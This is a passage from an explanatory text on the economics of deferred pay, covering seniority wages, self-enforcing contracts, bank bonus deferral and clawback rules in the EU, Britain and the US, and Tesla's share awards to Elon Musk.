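Once the worker has started, they have no reason to stop. Even if working costs 2 on the second day, finishing the job leaves them with about 1.32 (the 4.82 payment minus that 2 and about 1.5 for the third day), while stopping leaves them with nothing. The pay promised for starting acts as a deposit that the employer can use again on each later day, so the employer needs to add only 1.5, the average cost, for each extra day.

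The participation constraint holds on every day, but not after every outcome. A worker whose cost is 1.78 on the first day and 2 on the next two ends up 0.96 worse off than if they had stayed at home. Liu (2025) accepts this in an earlier version of *Dynamic Reward Design*, because workers cannot take back work they have already done.

The employer needs to hold back only part of the 4.82. It could pay 1.5 after the second day, 1.5 after the third and the remaining 1.82 later, and the worker would still turn up on the most expensive days. Uber uses a scheme of this kind when it gives drivers a bonus for a run of consecutive trips and adds it to the receipt for the last one.

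The result fails if the worker is more impatient than the employer, as in the loan example, or needs rent money before the job ends. It also fails if the worker doubts that the employer will pay, because the employer may owe all the pay by the last day.

### Seniority pay as a deposit

The economist Edward Lazear argued in 1979 that employers may prefer pay that rises with age even if productivity doesn't. Suppose a career lasts three years, and the worker could earn 100 a year elsewhere. Shirking is worth 10 a year to the worker. The firm catches half of those who shirk and dismisses them at the end of the year, after paying that year's wage. To deter shirking, dismissal has to cost the worker at least 20, since a one-in-two chance of losing 20 just offsets the gain of 10.

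| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | On retirement | Total | Cost of dismissal in years 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Low start and a pension | 80 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 300 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Wage floor of 100 and a pension | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 320 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Everything on retirement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 100, 200, 300 |

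A flat wage does not deter shirking, because a dismissed worker can earn the same elsewhere. With a low starting wage and a pension, the worker in effect deposits 20 in the first year and gets it back on retirement. This single deposit deters shirking in all three years. Total pay is 300, the same as the worker could earn elsewhere, so the worker is just willing to take the job. A firm that hired people one year at a time would need to pay a bonus of 20 every year, bringing total pay to 360.

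Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, had already suggested an explicit version of the deposit for officials who might take bribes. The government pays them enough to make the job worth keeping and recovers the cost by charging them an entrance fee.

If wages cannot fall below 100, because of a legal minimum or because new workers have no savings, the firm has to pay 320. The extra 20 is a rent, and it will attract more applicants than the firm has jobs.

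Low starting pay is also an imperfect deposit, because the worker pays it in gradually. If the firm dismissed shirkers as soon as it caught them, someone caught in the first week would have given up less than half a unit of pay and could still earn nearly 300 elsewhere. An entrance fee of 20 on the first day would avoid this problem. In *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, Akerlof and Katz (1989) call what a worker loses on dismissal a "trust fund" and show that rising wages are not a perfect substitute for an up-front bond. Their working paper (Akerlof and Katz, 1988) finds that without an entrance fee, the best schedule pays more than the market-clearing level in a variety of simple cases.

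### When the payer breaks the promise

The firm gains 20 if it falsely accuses the worker of shirking just before retirement. Johnson & Johnson was in a similar position, because it saved money whenever an Auris robot missed a milestone. Instalments reduce this danger. Low starting pay with a pension and a single payment on retirement both deter shirking at a total cost of 300, but the worker has to trust the firm with only 20 under the first scheme and with 300 under the second. The firm should therefore hold back enough to deter shirking and pay the rest as it goes.

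A firm that keeps hiring has some reason to be honest, since later applicants who heard about a false accusation would refuse the low starting wage. That reason is much weaker for a firm about to close.

The evidence that firms keep such promises is indirect. In later work on pensions, Lazear concluded that many firms in effect give severance pay by offering more valuable pensions to people who retire early, and that earnings rise with age much faster than productivity does. Suppose the worker's output falls to 60 in the third year, when their time would be worth 80 elsewhere. The firm still owes 120, so the worker wants to stay. If the firm pays 50 to end the job early, it loses 50 instead of 60, and the worker gets 130 instead of 120. A firm that could dismiss older workers freely would not need to buy them out, but unions or the courts, rather than its reputation, might prevent the dismissals.

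Lazear's theory also offers an explanation of mandatory retirement. If the firm adds the 20 to the third year's wage instead of paying a pension, the worker earns 120 for output worth 100. The worker would then want a fourth year on the same terms even if time at home were worth 110, so the firm needs a date on which the job ends.

*A test of Lazear's mandatory retirement model* (Stern and Todd, 2000) uses survey data on older American men. As the theory predicts, firms with pension plans also tended to have mandatory retirement. But the men's retirement decisions contradicted an important prediction about how mandatory retirement relates to early retirement. The theory seems to explain how firms combine pensions and mandatory retirement better than it explains when workers retire.

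Congress abolished mandatory retirement for most American workers in 1986. In Lazear's terms, a law against age discrimination makes deferred pay more expensive by removing the fixed retirement date. But it also makes it riskier for a firm to dismiss older workers to save money, so younger workers have more reason to believe the firm's promises.

### Agreements that no court enforces

*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) considers an employer that honours the current year's terms but can end the relationship before the next year, and a worker who can take the year's wage and not work. An agreement is self-enforcing if the worker never gains by taking the wage without working and the employer never expects a loss from continuing.

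Suppose producing *h* costs the worker *h*²/200 in effort. A worker who loses the job earns the equivalent of 16 a year elsewhere. Both sides count each year's money at half the value of the previous year's. The table shows the best the employer can do under three kinds of agreement, with totals in today's money.

| Agreement | Yearly output | Yearly pay | Employer's total | Worker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
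| Same terms every year | 50 | 41 | 18 | 57 |
| Low pay in the first year | 80 | 16, then 80 | 64 | 32 |
| Low early pay that always covers the effort | 57, then 80 | 16, 48, then 80 | 57 | 32 |

If the terms are the same every year, a worker who shirks gets 41 now and 16 a year from next year on, which is worth 16 today, for a total of 57. A worker who doesn't shirk gets 28.5 a year after the cost of effort, also worth 57 today, so the worker is just willing to work. If the employer moves pay from this year to next year, the worker has more to lose by shirking now, and the employer can ask for more work. The employer can keep delaying pay until it expects no profit from later years, but if it delayed any more, it would end the relationship.

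If pay always has to cover the cost of effort, the change takes longer. At first the worker earns nothing beyond that cost, and output rises until the terms of the agreement stop changing. In Ray's version of this example, junior employees feel overworked for their pay and senior ones feel underworked, although the seniors work longer hours.

Ray proves that every efficient self-enforcing agreement eventually reaches the best possible terms for the worker. Bargaining power affects only the early years. A worker with all the power would receive 80 from the start, so nothing would be deferred. The same reasoning applies to lending without courts. A lender starts with small loans and increases them, so that a borrower who defaults loses access to larger ones. But if people are patient enough, the threat of losing the relationship may sustain the agreement without any deferral.

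With the low first-year wage, the employer earns 64 in the first year and nothing afterwards, so it would like to replace the worker every year and pay 16 again. Workers who foresaw this would not work for 16. Ray accepts that if replacing workers costs nothing, all efficient agreements must have the same terms every year, which in the example leaves the employer with 18 instead of 64. Low early pay becomes possible again if other workers can see how the employer behaved and punish it, or if finding and training a replacement is expensive. In the example, a replacement would have to cost at least 64 to keep the employer from breaking the full promise.

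Renegotiation can have the same effect as replacement. An employer that could use its original bargaining power again every year would never let pay rise, so the terms would stay flat. Ray thinks renegotiating this way might damage the reputation of an employer that deals with many workers. Ray leaves open how far pay would still be deferred if the worker were poorer and more impatient than the employer.

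### When both sides want to settle early

A deferred payment can fail even when everyone is honest, because both sides may want to settle early once the effort has been made, as the bank and the loan officer would. *Liquidity and Manipulation of Executive Compensation Schemes* (Axelson and Baliga, 2008) studies when a firm can still credibly promise a manager late pay.

Suppose a manager can make an effort, at a personal cost of 10, that gives a project a 20% chance of success. Without the effort it always fails. The manager values money paid after the result at 80% of money paid now, while the firm doesn't mind waiting. A bonus of 62.5 for success costs the firm 12.5 on average and is worth 10 to a manager who makes the effort, just enough to cover it. After the effort but before the result, both sides would prefer to replace the bonus with, say, 11 in cash. But the firm cannot see effort,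 so it would make the same offer to a manager who had done nothing, and a manager who expects the offer won't make the effort.

Whether pay can stay deferred depends on who knows how the project is going. Suppose a manager who works gets good or bad early news with equal chance, and the project then succeeds 30% of the time after good news and 10% after bad. If the firm sees the news too, it will always buy out the bonus for whatever it is then worth to the manager, so pay depends only on the news. The news is a weak sign of effort, because a manager who did nothing still gets good news about 44% of the time. To motivate effort, the firm would therefore have to pay 160 for good news, at an average cost of 80.

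If only the manager sees the news, the firm can offer a choice of 125 for success or 10 in cash now. After good news the bonus is worth 30 to the manager, who keeps it. After bad news it is worth 10, so the manager may as well take the cash. Effort therefore brings 20 on average and costs 10, which is just enough to make it worthwhile, since a manager who did nothing would get 10 by taking the cash. The firm pays 23.75 on average. It would have to offer 30 to buy out every manager, so it prefers to leave the contract alone. Its promise of late pay is credible because it can't see the manager's news.

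Axelson and Baliga use this to explain why companies give executives options that last about ten years but often let them start exercising after one. In the model, the firm cannot avoid letting pessimistic managers cash out early. Axelson and Baliga also cite a study of 1,200 public companies, which found unusually low share returns after executives exercised many options. This fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that weak boards let managers sell overpriced shares. The model allows only one round of renegotiation. With a second round, once the pessimists in the example had taken the cash, the firm would want to offer the remaining managers 30 for bonuses that would cost it 37.5 on average. Managers with bad news would then wait for the better offer.

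Axelson and Baliga conclude that laws that make company accounts more transparent could end some useful long-term contracts. Their argument applies most clearly when early results are weak evidence of effort and managers are not very impatient.

### Taking part at the start or at every date

A supplier may be able to refuse a contract only at the start, or to leave it at any date. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Dynamic Screening with Liquidity Constraints*, calculate how much a buyer loses when the supplier can leave at any date. The buyer needs one part in each of two periods and values each part at 1. The cost of making a part is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the supplier learns it at the start of the period. The table also gives results from Liu's formulas for the case Liu studies, in which the supplier can cover its own costs for a while but cannot pay the buyer.

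| What the supplier can bear | Buyer's profit | Supplier's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss, and it signs before knowing either cost | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any loss, but it knows its first cost when it signs | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Its own costs, but no payment to the buyer | 0.598 | 0.237 | 0.835 |
| No loss in either period | 0.571 | 0.242 | 0.813 |
| Separate deals for each period | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

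A supplier that can bear losses and knows neither cost would pay 1 at the start for a promise of 1 per part, so the buyer takes the whole gain. If the supplier already knows its first cost, the buyer can still promise 1 for the second part and charge 0.5 in the first period, which is what the promise is worth to the supplier on average. The buyer also offers 0.5 for the first part, the buyer's best price in a separate deal. These two amounts cancel, so a supplier that makes the first part receives nothing until the second period, when it gets 1.

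Letting the supplier leave after it learns its second cost would not reduce the buyer's profit, because a price of 1 covers any cost. The buyer's profit falls only when the supplier cannot afford to wait for payment or to pay in advance. If the supplier cannot take a loss in either period, the buyer's profit falls by 24%, from 0.75 to 0.571, and the total gain also falls because the supplier makes fewer parts.

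When the supplier cannot bear a loss, the buyer has to reward a low first-period cost with a higher price in the second period. A supplier that reports a cost of 0.2 gets 0.2 for the first part and an offer of 0.97 for the second. One that reports 0.5 gets 0.5 and then an offer of 0.58. If its cost is above about 0.61, the supplier makes no first part and is offered only 0.33 for the second. At very low first-period costs, the second offer rises above 1, so the buyer loses money on that part. These linked prices earn the buyer only 14% more than separate deals.

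The loss can be greater if the designer doesn't know how values will change over time. *Prior-free Dynamic Mechanism Design With Limited Liability* (Braverman, Schneider and Weinberg, 2021) studies a seller who offers an item in every round to bidders who can leave at any time and never pay more than the item is worth to them in that round. Without these limits, the seller could auction the whole series at the start and collect the second-highest bidder's total value. Under these limits, no mechanism can guarantee more than about 74% of that sum. The paper's best guarantee for two bidders is about 18%, so the true limit is somewhere in between.

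Their method is easiest to follow with a single buyer who values the whole series at 100, when the seller doesn't know in which rounds that value will arise. The seller starts by giving the buyer 37% of each item free. Every payment raises the share, and once the buyer has paid about 37 in total, the seller hands over whole items. The buyer has reason to pay as early as possible, and no mechanism can guarantee the seller a larger fraction of the buyer's value. After the last round, the seller returns a small sum if the buyer has kept to the terms, because the buyer would otherwise have no reason to pay in that round.

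## Bank bonuses that must be deferred and can be reclaimed

In the models so far, employers choose how much pay to hold back and for how long. Since the financial crisis of 2007–08, many governments have set minimums for banks.

Before the crisis, a bank could pay bonuses out of that year's profit on loans that would take years to fail. The problem is worst for events that rarely happen. Suppose a trader sells insurance against an event with a 5% chance of happening each year, charging 1 a year and paying out 30 if it happens. The business loses 0.5 a year on average, but it has an 86% chance of making a profit three years in a row, in which case a trader paid yearly collects three bonuses.

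In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, adopted principles meant to reduce excessive risk-taking, and its members then wrote deferral into their own rules. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said in 2014 that pay schemes had "overvalued the present and heavily discounted the future" (quoted in Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*).

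### The rules in the EU and Britain

The European rules cover "material risk takers", the staff whose work can significantly change how risky a bank is. They include directors, senior managers, heads of important units and people who can approve very large loans. Britain also expects banks to consider including their highest-paid 0.3% of staff. At Barclays, the rules covered 1,746 people in 2020.

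The EU (2013) set its minimums in a directive it has since amended. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets Britain's minimums in the *Remuneration* chapter of the PRA Rulebook.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus to defer | At least 40%, or 60% if the bonus is particularly high | At least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest |
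| Minimum deferral | Four to five years, and five for senior managers of significant banks | Four years |
| Share of the bonus in shares or similar instruments | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Cap on the bonus | Equal to fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders approve | None |
| Staff exempt from deferral | Bonus of at most €50,000 and at most a third of total pay | Total pay of at most £660,000, with a bonus of at most 33% of it |
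| Banks exempt from deferral | Most with assets up to €5 billion | Those with assets up to £4 billion, or £20 billion if their business is simple |

The deferred part can vest in equal yearly instalments, so the minimum deferral period applies only to the last one. In both places staff must promise not to hedge or insure their bonuses, since a banker who did so would no longer care whether the bonus vested. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD* set out how banks should classify pay as fixed or variable, which matters when variable pay is capped as a multiple of fixed pay.

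Regulators use "malus" for cancelling a bonus that has not yet vested and "clawback" for recovering one that has. The EU requires banks to be able to cancel or recover up to the whole bonus, under criteria that each bank sets. Those criteria must cover staff who share responsibility for significant losses or who fail to meet standards of fitness.

British rules are more specific. A bank should cut unvested pay if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or serious error, if the bank or the person's unit suffers a material downturn, or if its risk management fails badly. It must make all reasonable efforts to recover vested pay in the same circumstances, except when there is only a downturn. Pay remains subject to clawback for at least seven years from the award, and a bank can extend this to ten years for senior managers if an investigation is still open.

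### Britain shortens the wait

Until October 2025, Britain had the longer deferral periods. Higher-paid senior managers had to wait seven years for the last part of a bonus, and under the earlier text of the PRA Rulebook, none of the deferred part could vest in the first three years. Once deferred shares vested, managers had to hold them for another 6 to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The table applies the minimums to a senior manager's £1 million bonus, excluding the holding period.

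| | Before the change | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Vesting | £120,000 a year, from the third year to the seventh | £117,000 a year, from the first year to the fourth |
| Average wait, counting the part paid at once | 3 years | 1.2 years |
| Unvested pay just after an award, if the manager gets £1 million every year | £3 million | £1.17 million |

The manager now has about 60% less unvested pay to lose. The drop is larger than the cut in the deferral period from seven years to four suggests, because vesting also starts two years earlier and the higher deferral rate applies only above £660,000.

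The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), the policy statement that made the change, gives several reasons. One period for everyone is simpler, and four years is closer to what most other countries require, which should help British banks compete for staff. The PRA also expects banks to shift some pay from salaries to bonuses if bonus rules are less onerous. More pay would then be at risk, and banks could cut costs more easily in a downturn.

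The PRA first proposed a five-year deferral for senior managers. It settled on four years after an internal analysis of how long banks take to discover the harm done by bad decisions. In recent years, about 70% of that harm came to light within four years, but less than half within three.

That figure is weaker support for the change than it looks. A manager's £1 million bonus has only £117,000 left to vest after the third year, and more than half of the problems in the PRA's analysis had not yet emerged by then. The PRA responds that banks must freeze vesting for anyone under investigation and can also cut awards from other years. This works for a manager who stays and keeps earning bonuses, but someone who has left has no new awards to cut, so the bank may have to rely on clawback.

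### Reclaiming pay in the United States

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress told regulators to write rules on incentive pay at financial firms. The regulators proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but completed neither set, so American banks have largely chosen their own deferral periods.

The same act ordered a clawback rule for all listed companies, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in October 2022. Stock exchanges now require each listed company to have a written clawback policy, which companies had to adopt by December 2023. If a company has to correct a material error in its accounts, it must recover any extra incentive pay that its executive officers received over the previous three financial years because of the error. For example, if a chief executive received $2 million for hitting a profit target but would have received $1.4 million on the corrected figures,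 the company must recover $600,000. This applies even if the chief executive had nothing to do with the error, and the company may not insure the executive against the loss.

National Law Review's *UK PRA Clawbacks*, which compared the British and American approaches when both were still proposals, noted that British clawback has more triggers but leaves the bank some discretion. The American rule leaves almost none, and it is easier to enforce because the company only has to compare two calculations. But it doesn't cover the insurance-selling trader, who isn't an executive officer and whose profits may have been recorded correctly every year until the disaster. It also gives executives a reason to resist correcting the accounts.

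### The bank still chooses how much care to pay for

Hoffmann and colleagues, who built the loan officer model, dispute a common argument for deferral rules, that bankers who wait longer for their money will be more careful. They argue that bankers don't write their own contracts. Shareholders decide how much care to pay for, and they can still change the size of the bonus and the salary after a deferral rule is imposed.

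In their model, shareholders pay for too little care because they expect the government to rescue the bank's creditors. Lenders who expect a rescue don't charge a risky bank more, so taxpayers bear part of the cost of failure. A deferral rule doesn't change this and only makes some contracts more expensive, like a tax. Its effect on care depends on whether the tax falls more heavily on contracts that produce little care or on those that produce a lot.

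In a numerical version of the model, each point of care cuts the bank's chance of failure by one percentage point a year. The manager's effort cost is 0.02 for one point, 0.08 for two, 0.18 for three, 0.32 for four and 0.50 for five. The manager could earn 4 elsewhere and, like the loan officer, discounts future money by 10% a year more than the bank.

The bank pays a bonus if it survives for *t* years. An extra point of care raises the chance of surviving that long by about *t* percent, and so raises the value of the bonus to the manager by the same proportion. The manager stops adding care when this gain only just covers the extra effort. If the bonus is worth B today, the manager chooses *y* points of care when

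B × *t*/100 = 0.04*y*, or B × *t* = 4*y*.

For three points, B × *t* has to be 12. The package must be worth 4.18 to match the outside offer and cover the effort, so the bank can pay all of it after 12 ÷ 4.18 = 2.9 years. For four points, B × *t* has to be 16 and the package must be worth 4.32, so the wait is 3.7 years. The outside offer largely fixes the package's value, so the bank gets more care by waiting for better evidence.

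The next table uses invented figures to compare the value to shareholders of each additional point of care with its cost to them under different rules.

| Extra point of care | Gain to shareholders | Cost with no rule | Cost with a four-year minimum | Cost with a ten-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
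| Fourth | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Fifth | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

With no rule, the bank pays for three points of care, because a fourth would cost more than it is worth to shareholders. When bonuses must be deferred for at least four years, it pays for four points. The rule raises the total cost of three points from 5.57 to 5.66, since the bank would have preferred to pay after 2.9 years. It raises the cost of four points only from 6.26 to 6.29, because the bank would already have waited nearly four years, and it doesn't affect the cost of five. The added cost of the fourth point therefore falls from 0.69 to 0.63, although no contract becomes cheaper overall.

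Hoffmann and colleagues prove that a minimum deferral period slightly longer than the bank would choose always increases care when the outside offer determines the value of the pay package. It also improves welfare in their model, because taxpayers gain from the extra care and the cost to the bank is small.

A ten-year minimum reduces care instead. The bank must spend 2.72 for every 1 that the manager values today, and each extra point of care requires a bonus worth another 0.4. That adds 0.69 to the bank's costs, before counting the manager's effort, compared with 0.49 under the four-year rule. A second point of care no longer justifies its cost, so the bank chooses one, fewer than it would with no rule. Hoffmann and colleagues show that care falls towards zero as the minimum grows, whatever the manager's outside offers.

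The bank makes up the rest of the package in salary. Under the ten-year rule, the bonus that produces one point of care is worth only 0.4, and the bank pays the other 3.62 on the first day. Even the four-year rule leads to 0.32 in fixed pay. A minimum of 3.7 years would avoid this and still produce four points of care. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore suggest that a rise in fixed pay after a new rule could be a sign that regulators have gone too far.

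### Managers with few other offers

A manager whose outside offer is poor earns a rent. The bank can then induce more care by enlarging the bonus or deferring it longer, and it picks the cheaper way, so the contracts that induce the most care may no longer be those with the longest deferral.

In the example, as with loans that default at a constant rate, the best wait for such a manager is ten years whatever the level of care. A minimum wait slightly above ten years has almost no effect, and a much longer one reduces care. With other patterns of failure, even a small extra delay can matter. In one family of cases studied by Hoffmann and colleagues, it increases care if each later year of survival is stronger evidence of care than the one before, and reduces care if each is weaker evidence. A regulator would need to know which pattern applied.

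The effect can even change direction as the minimum deferral period rises. A longer wait shrinks the manager's rent. Once the rent is gone, the outside offer again determines the value of the package, and a longer minimum increases care for a while before the cost of delay outweighs this gain.

This is an argument against one deferral period for everyone. A trader who could move to a hedge fund probably has a better outside offer than a private banker whose skills are useful mainly at other banks. If those banks face the same rule, they can also offer less, so the private banker's outside option worsens. Britain's single four-year period is simpler than what it replaced, but in the model a single minimum is likely to be wrong for some of the people it covers.

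These results assume that shareholders get the contracts they want. Where weak boards let managers arrange early pay for themselves, a deferral rule could help shareholders as well as taxpayers. A rule might also help a bank that can't keep a promise to pay late, since a legal minimum deferral period prevents it from paying early. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the rule would then act as a subsidy for some levels of care. Their case against strict deferral is therefore strongest for banks with strong owners who keep to their contracts.

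### What clawback adds

Requiring banks to reclaim bonuses after a failure changes nothing in this model. A bank that has to defer a bonus for four years already pays it only if the bank survives that long, since that is the cheapest way to use the evidence. The bank can also avoid the requirement by moving money into salary, which the rules on bonuses don't cover.

Extending clawback to salaries would close that gap. Suppose the whole package, including salary, depended on the bank surviving four years. To attract the manager, the package would have to be worth at least 4 plus the cost of effort. A manager with that much at stake would choose about 4.4 points of care, and the bank could no longer induce less. British regulators considered this step around 2015. It would be severe, because an ordinary employee with a mortgage can't live on pay that may have to be returned.

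In the model, the only possible bad news is the bank's failure. In practice, clawback also applies when a banker's misconduct comes to light while the bank is healthy. In Britain it remains possible for years after the last instalment has vested, so banks can reclaim bonuses on evidence that emerges too late for malus.

In principle, clawback can also replace deferral. Instead of promising the loan officer a bonus of 5.17 after seven years, the bank could pay 5.17 on the first day and require the officer to return it if the loan fails within seven years. This creates the same incentive and costs the bank the same 4.48 on average, but it is worth 4.83 to a careful officer instead of 2.23, because the officer doesn't have to wait. A bank competing for staff could use that difference to pay less. The arrangement works only if the officer still has the money when the loan fails. Hoffmann and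 colleagues therefore regard malus as more important than clawback in practice.

### Capital requirements as an alternative

A capital requirement sets how much of a bank's funding must come from shareholders, whose money absorbs losses first. When shareholders provide more, they lose more if the bank fails, so each point of care is worth more to them. In the example, if this added 0.05 to their gain from each point, the fourth would be worth 0.70 to them, and the bank would pay for it without a deferral rule.

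Hoffmann and colleagues prefer this approach because it addresses the reason shareholders want too little care and leaves the design of contracts to the people who know most about the staff. The less capital regulators require, the longer the deferral period must be to compensate. Below a certain level of capital, no deferral rule alone can bring care up to the best achievable level, because the delay needed would be so long that it would backfire.

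Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that regulators should control pay only when something limits their use of capital requirements. This preference for capital requirements depends on the source of the problem, because raising them does nothing about an employee who hides risks from the bank's own shareholders.

### What happened when the rules came in

Direct evidence on deferral is limited because most countries changed several rules at once. Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna (2021) compared British banks with firms outside Britain's pay rules. They found that after the rules took effect, the banks contributed less to risk in the financial system and more chief executives left without being forced out. Regulators wanted the fall in risk, but British banks were also raising capital in those years, so the pay rules may not explain all of it.

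Vittoria Cerasi and colleagues compared the pay of bank chief executives in countries that did and did not write the Financial Stability Board's principles into law. In countries that did, pay depended less on short-term profit and more on risk. This shows that contracts changed, which is a necessary first step, but not that the banks became safer.

Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that banks raised fixed pay to compensate for the EU's cap on bonuses, with no reduction in risk-taking. More executives left on average, but the increase came from chief executives of poorly performing banks.

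Hoffmann and colleagues cite this work to support their prediction that banks respond to regulation by shifting pay into salaries, which suggests that outside offers matter. But a bonus cap by itself forces that shift if a bank wants to keep total pay the same, so the result is poor evidence that deferral periods are too long. It does support their criticism of the cap, which discourages care in their model because more care requires a larger bonus. Britain abolished its own cap in 2023.

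Evidence on earnings management comes mainly from American companies that adopted clawback voluntarily, before the listing rule. Lilian Chan and colleagues matched them with similar companies that had not. The adopters later had to correct their accounts less often, but their managers relied more on other ways to lift reported profit, such as cutting research spending, and total earnings management did not fall. Companies that volunteer for clawback may differ from those that the law compels, but the finding still points to a weakness in the American rule, because cutting research to hit a target never requires a company to correct its accounts.

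### When a new employer replaces the lost bonus

Bankers who resign usually forfeit their unvested bonuses, so a new employer often pays a "buy-out" to replace what they give up. If it pays in cash on the first day, the banker no longer loses anything when the old loans fail. A British senior manager could then secure the £1.17 million they might have at stake by changing jobs, and would have good reason to do so if they expected losses to surface soon.

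The EU requires buy-outs to carry their own deferral and clawback terms. For contracts agreed since 2017, Britain goes further and keeps the old employer involved. The banker obtains a statement from the old bank listing the unvested pay and how long it would have stayed at risk. The new bank can't pay more than that amount or release it sooner. If the old bank later finds that it would have cut or reclaimed the pay, it notifies the new bank, which must reduce the buy-out or try to recover it. According to Mondaq's *UK Prudential Regulation Authority Publishes Final Rules for Buy-Outs of Variable Remuneration*, a new employer can ask the PRA for a waiver if it considers the old bank's decision unfair, though the PRA expected few requests.

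The British rules apply only when both employers are subject to the PRA's pay rules, so a hedge fund can still pay cash. The old bank may ask for a reduction because of misconduct, serious error or a failure of risk management, but not because its profits have collapsed. A manager who leaves before a downturn therefore keeps money that colleagues who stayed may lose.

The old bank also has little to gain from reporting a problem, because the new bank keeps any money cut from the buy-out. The old bank would have to investigate, hear the former employee's objections and risk a lawsuit if it decided unfairly.

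## Tesla's share awards to Elon Musk, 2018 and 2025

Tesla, the American electric carmaker, chose a long wait for its chief executive, Elon Musk, although bank regulators impose such waits because they doubt that companies will choose them. In September 2025 its board granted Musk shares that could be worth about $1 trillion, none of which he can sell before 2033 unless Tesla changes hands. An earlier award, from January 2018, had no such wait and led to a lawsuit over whether a court can take away pay after the executive has done the work.

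### What the two awards promised

The 2018 award gave Musk options to buy Tesla shares at a fixed price of $23.34, adjusted for later share splits. The options came in twelve tranches, each covering about 1% of the company. To earn a tranche, Musk had to meet one target for the total market value of Tesla's shares and one for the company's operations. Tesla was worth about $59 billion at the time of the award, and the market-value targets rose from $100 billion to $650 billion in steps of $50 billion. The operating targets were eight levels of yearly revenue, from $20 billion to $175 billion, and eight levels of adjusted EBITDA, from $1.5 billion to $14 billion. The full award required only twelve of these sixteen operating targets, and Tesla had met twelve by early 2023.

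Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator, contains the agreement for the 2025 award. The award has twelve tranches of 35,311,992 shares each. The first tranche requires a market value of $2 trillion and any one of twelve operating targets, the next $2.5 trillion and any two, and so on up to $8.5 trillion and all twelve.

Four of the operating targets are for Tesla to deliver 20 million vehicles in total, reach 10 million subscriptions to its driving software, deliver 1 million robots and run 1 million driverless taxis. The other eight are levels of adjusted EBITDA over four consecutive quarters. They rise from $50 billion to $400 billion, and Tesla must reach the $400 billion level in three separate years. For the last two tranches, Musk also needs a board-approved succession plan.

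| | 2018 award | 2025 award |
|---|---|---|
| What Musk can receive | Options on 303,960,630 shares at $23.34 | 423,743,904 shares, less $334.09 for each one that vests |
| Market-value targets | $100 billion to $650 billion | $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion |
| Operating targets | Any 12 of 16 revenue and profit levels | 4 product targets and 8 profit levels |
| Vesting | As soon as the board certifies the targets | 7.5 or 10 years after the grant |
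| Limit on sales | Five years after Musk exercises the options | Five years after Musk earns the shares, or until they vest if that is later |

The deduction of $334.09 per share is the share price on the day of the grant, so Musk gains only from growth after that day, as he would with an option. Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consulting firm, estimated the award at about 12% of Tesla's shares. At a market value of $8.5 trillion, that stake would be worth $1.02 trillion, or about $880 billion after the deductions.

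### Earning the shares and keeping them

Most executives' shares vest when they meet their targets, but the shares in Musk's 2025 award vest later. He earns a tranche when the board certifies that Tesla has met the targets, and he can vote those shares from then on. Tranches that he earns within five years of the grant vest in March 2033, and later ones in September 2035, provided he still has a senior job at Tesla.

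| Musk earns a tranche in | It vests in | He can sell from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2028 | March 2033 | September 2033 |
| August 2030 | March 2033 | August 2035 |
| October 2030 | September 2035 | October 2035 |
| August 2035 | September 2035 | August 2040 |

Musk earns shares by achieving results, and they vest if he stays. With each tranche he earns, he has more to lose by leaving, much like the worker whose pension acts as a deposit. Tesla cannot keep this deposit by dismissing him without cause, because everything he has already earned would then vest at once. The same happens if he dies or becomes disabled. The agreement defines cause narrowly, as gross misconduct, a serious conviction or persistent refusal to follow the board's reasonable directions.

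The wait also exposes his reward to later changes in the share price. *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger* (Kirkham, 2026) puts the value of one tranche at $20 billion before the deduction if Tesla's market value is $2 trillion, which implies a share price of about $566. At that price, Musk would gain $8.2 billion after the deduction. If the price fell to $400 by the vesting date, he would keep $2.3 billion, and below $334.09 he would get nothing. He would still have earned the tranche, because the agreement treats a target as permanently met once Tesla has met it.

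The two fixed vesting dates create some odd incentives. If Musk earns a tranche in October 2030 instead of August, he must stay two and a half years longer to keep it, so he has a reason to hurry to achieve results by the summer of 2030. He also benefits from a high share price on the vesting day, because unless he pays the deduction in cash, Tesla withholds shares worth that amount at that day's closing price. With four tranches the deduction is $47.2 billion, and a closing price 5% above its usual level would save him shares worth about $2.2 billion.

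### Why each tranche needs two targets

A market-value target alone would reward luck, because share prices rise when interest rates fall or investors become excited, whatever the chief executive has done. If the award depended only on an operating target, it would reward growth even when that growth lost money, since a carmaker can sell more cars by cutting prices below cost. If Tesla did that, investors would presumably notice and its market value would fall.

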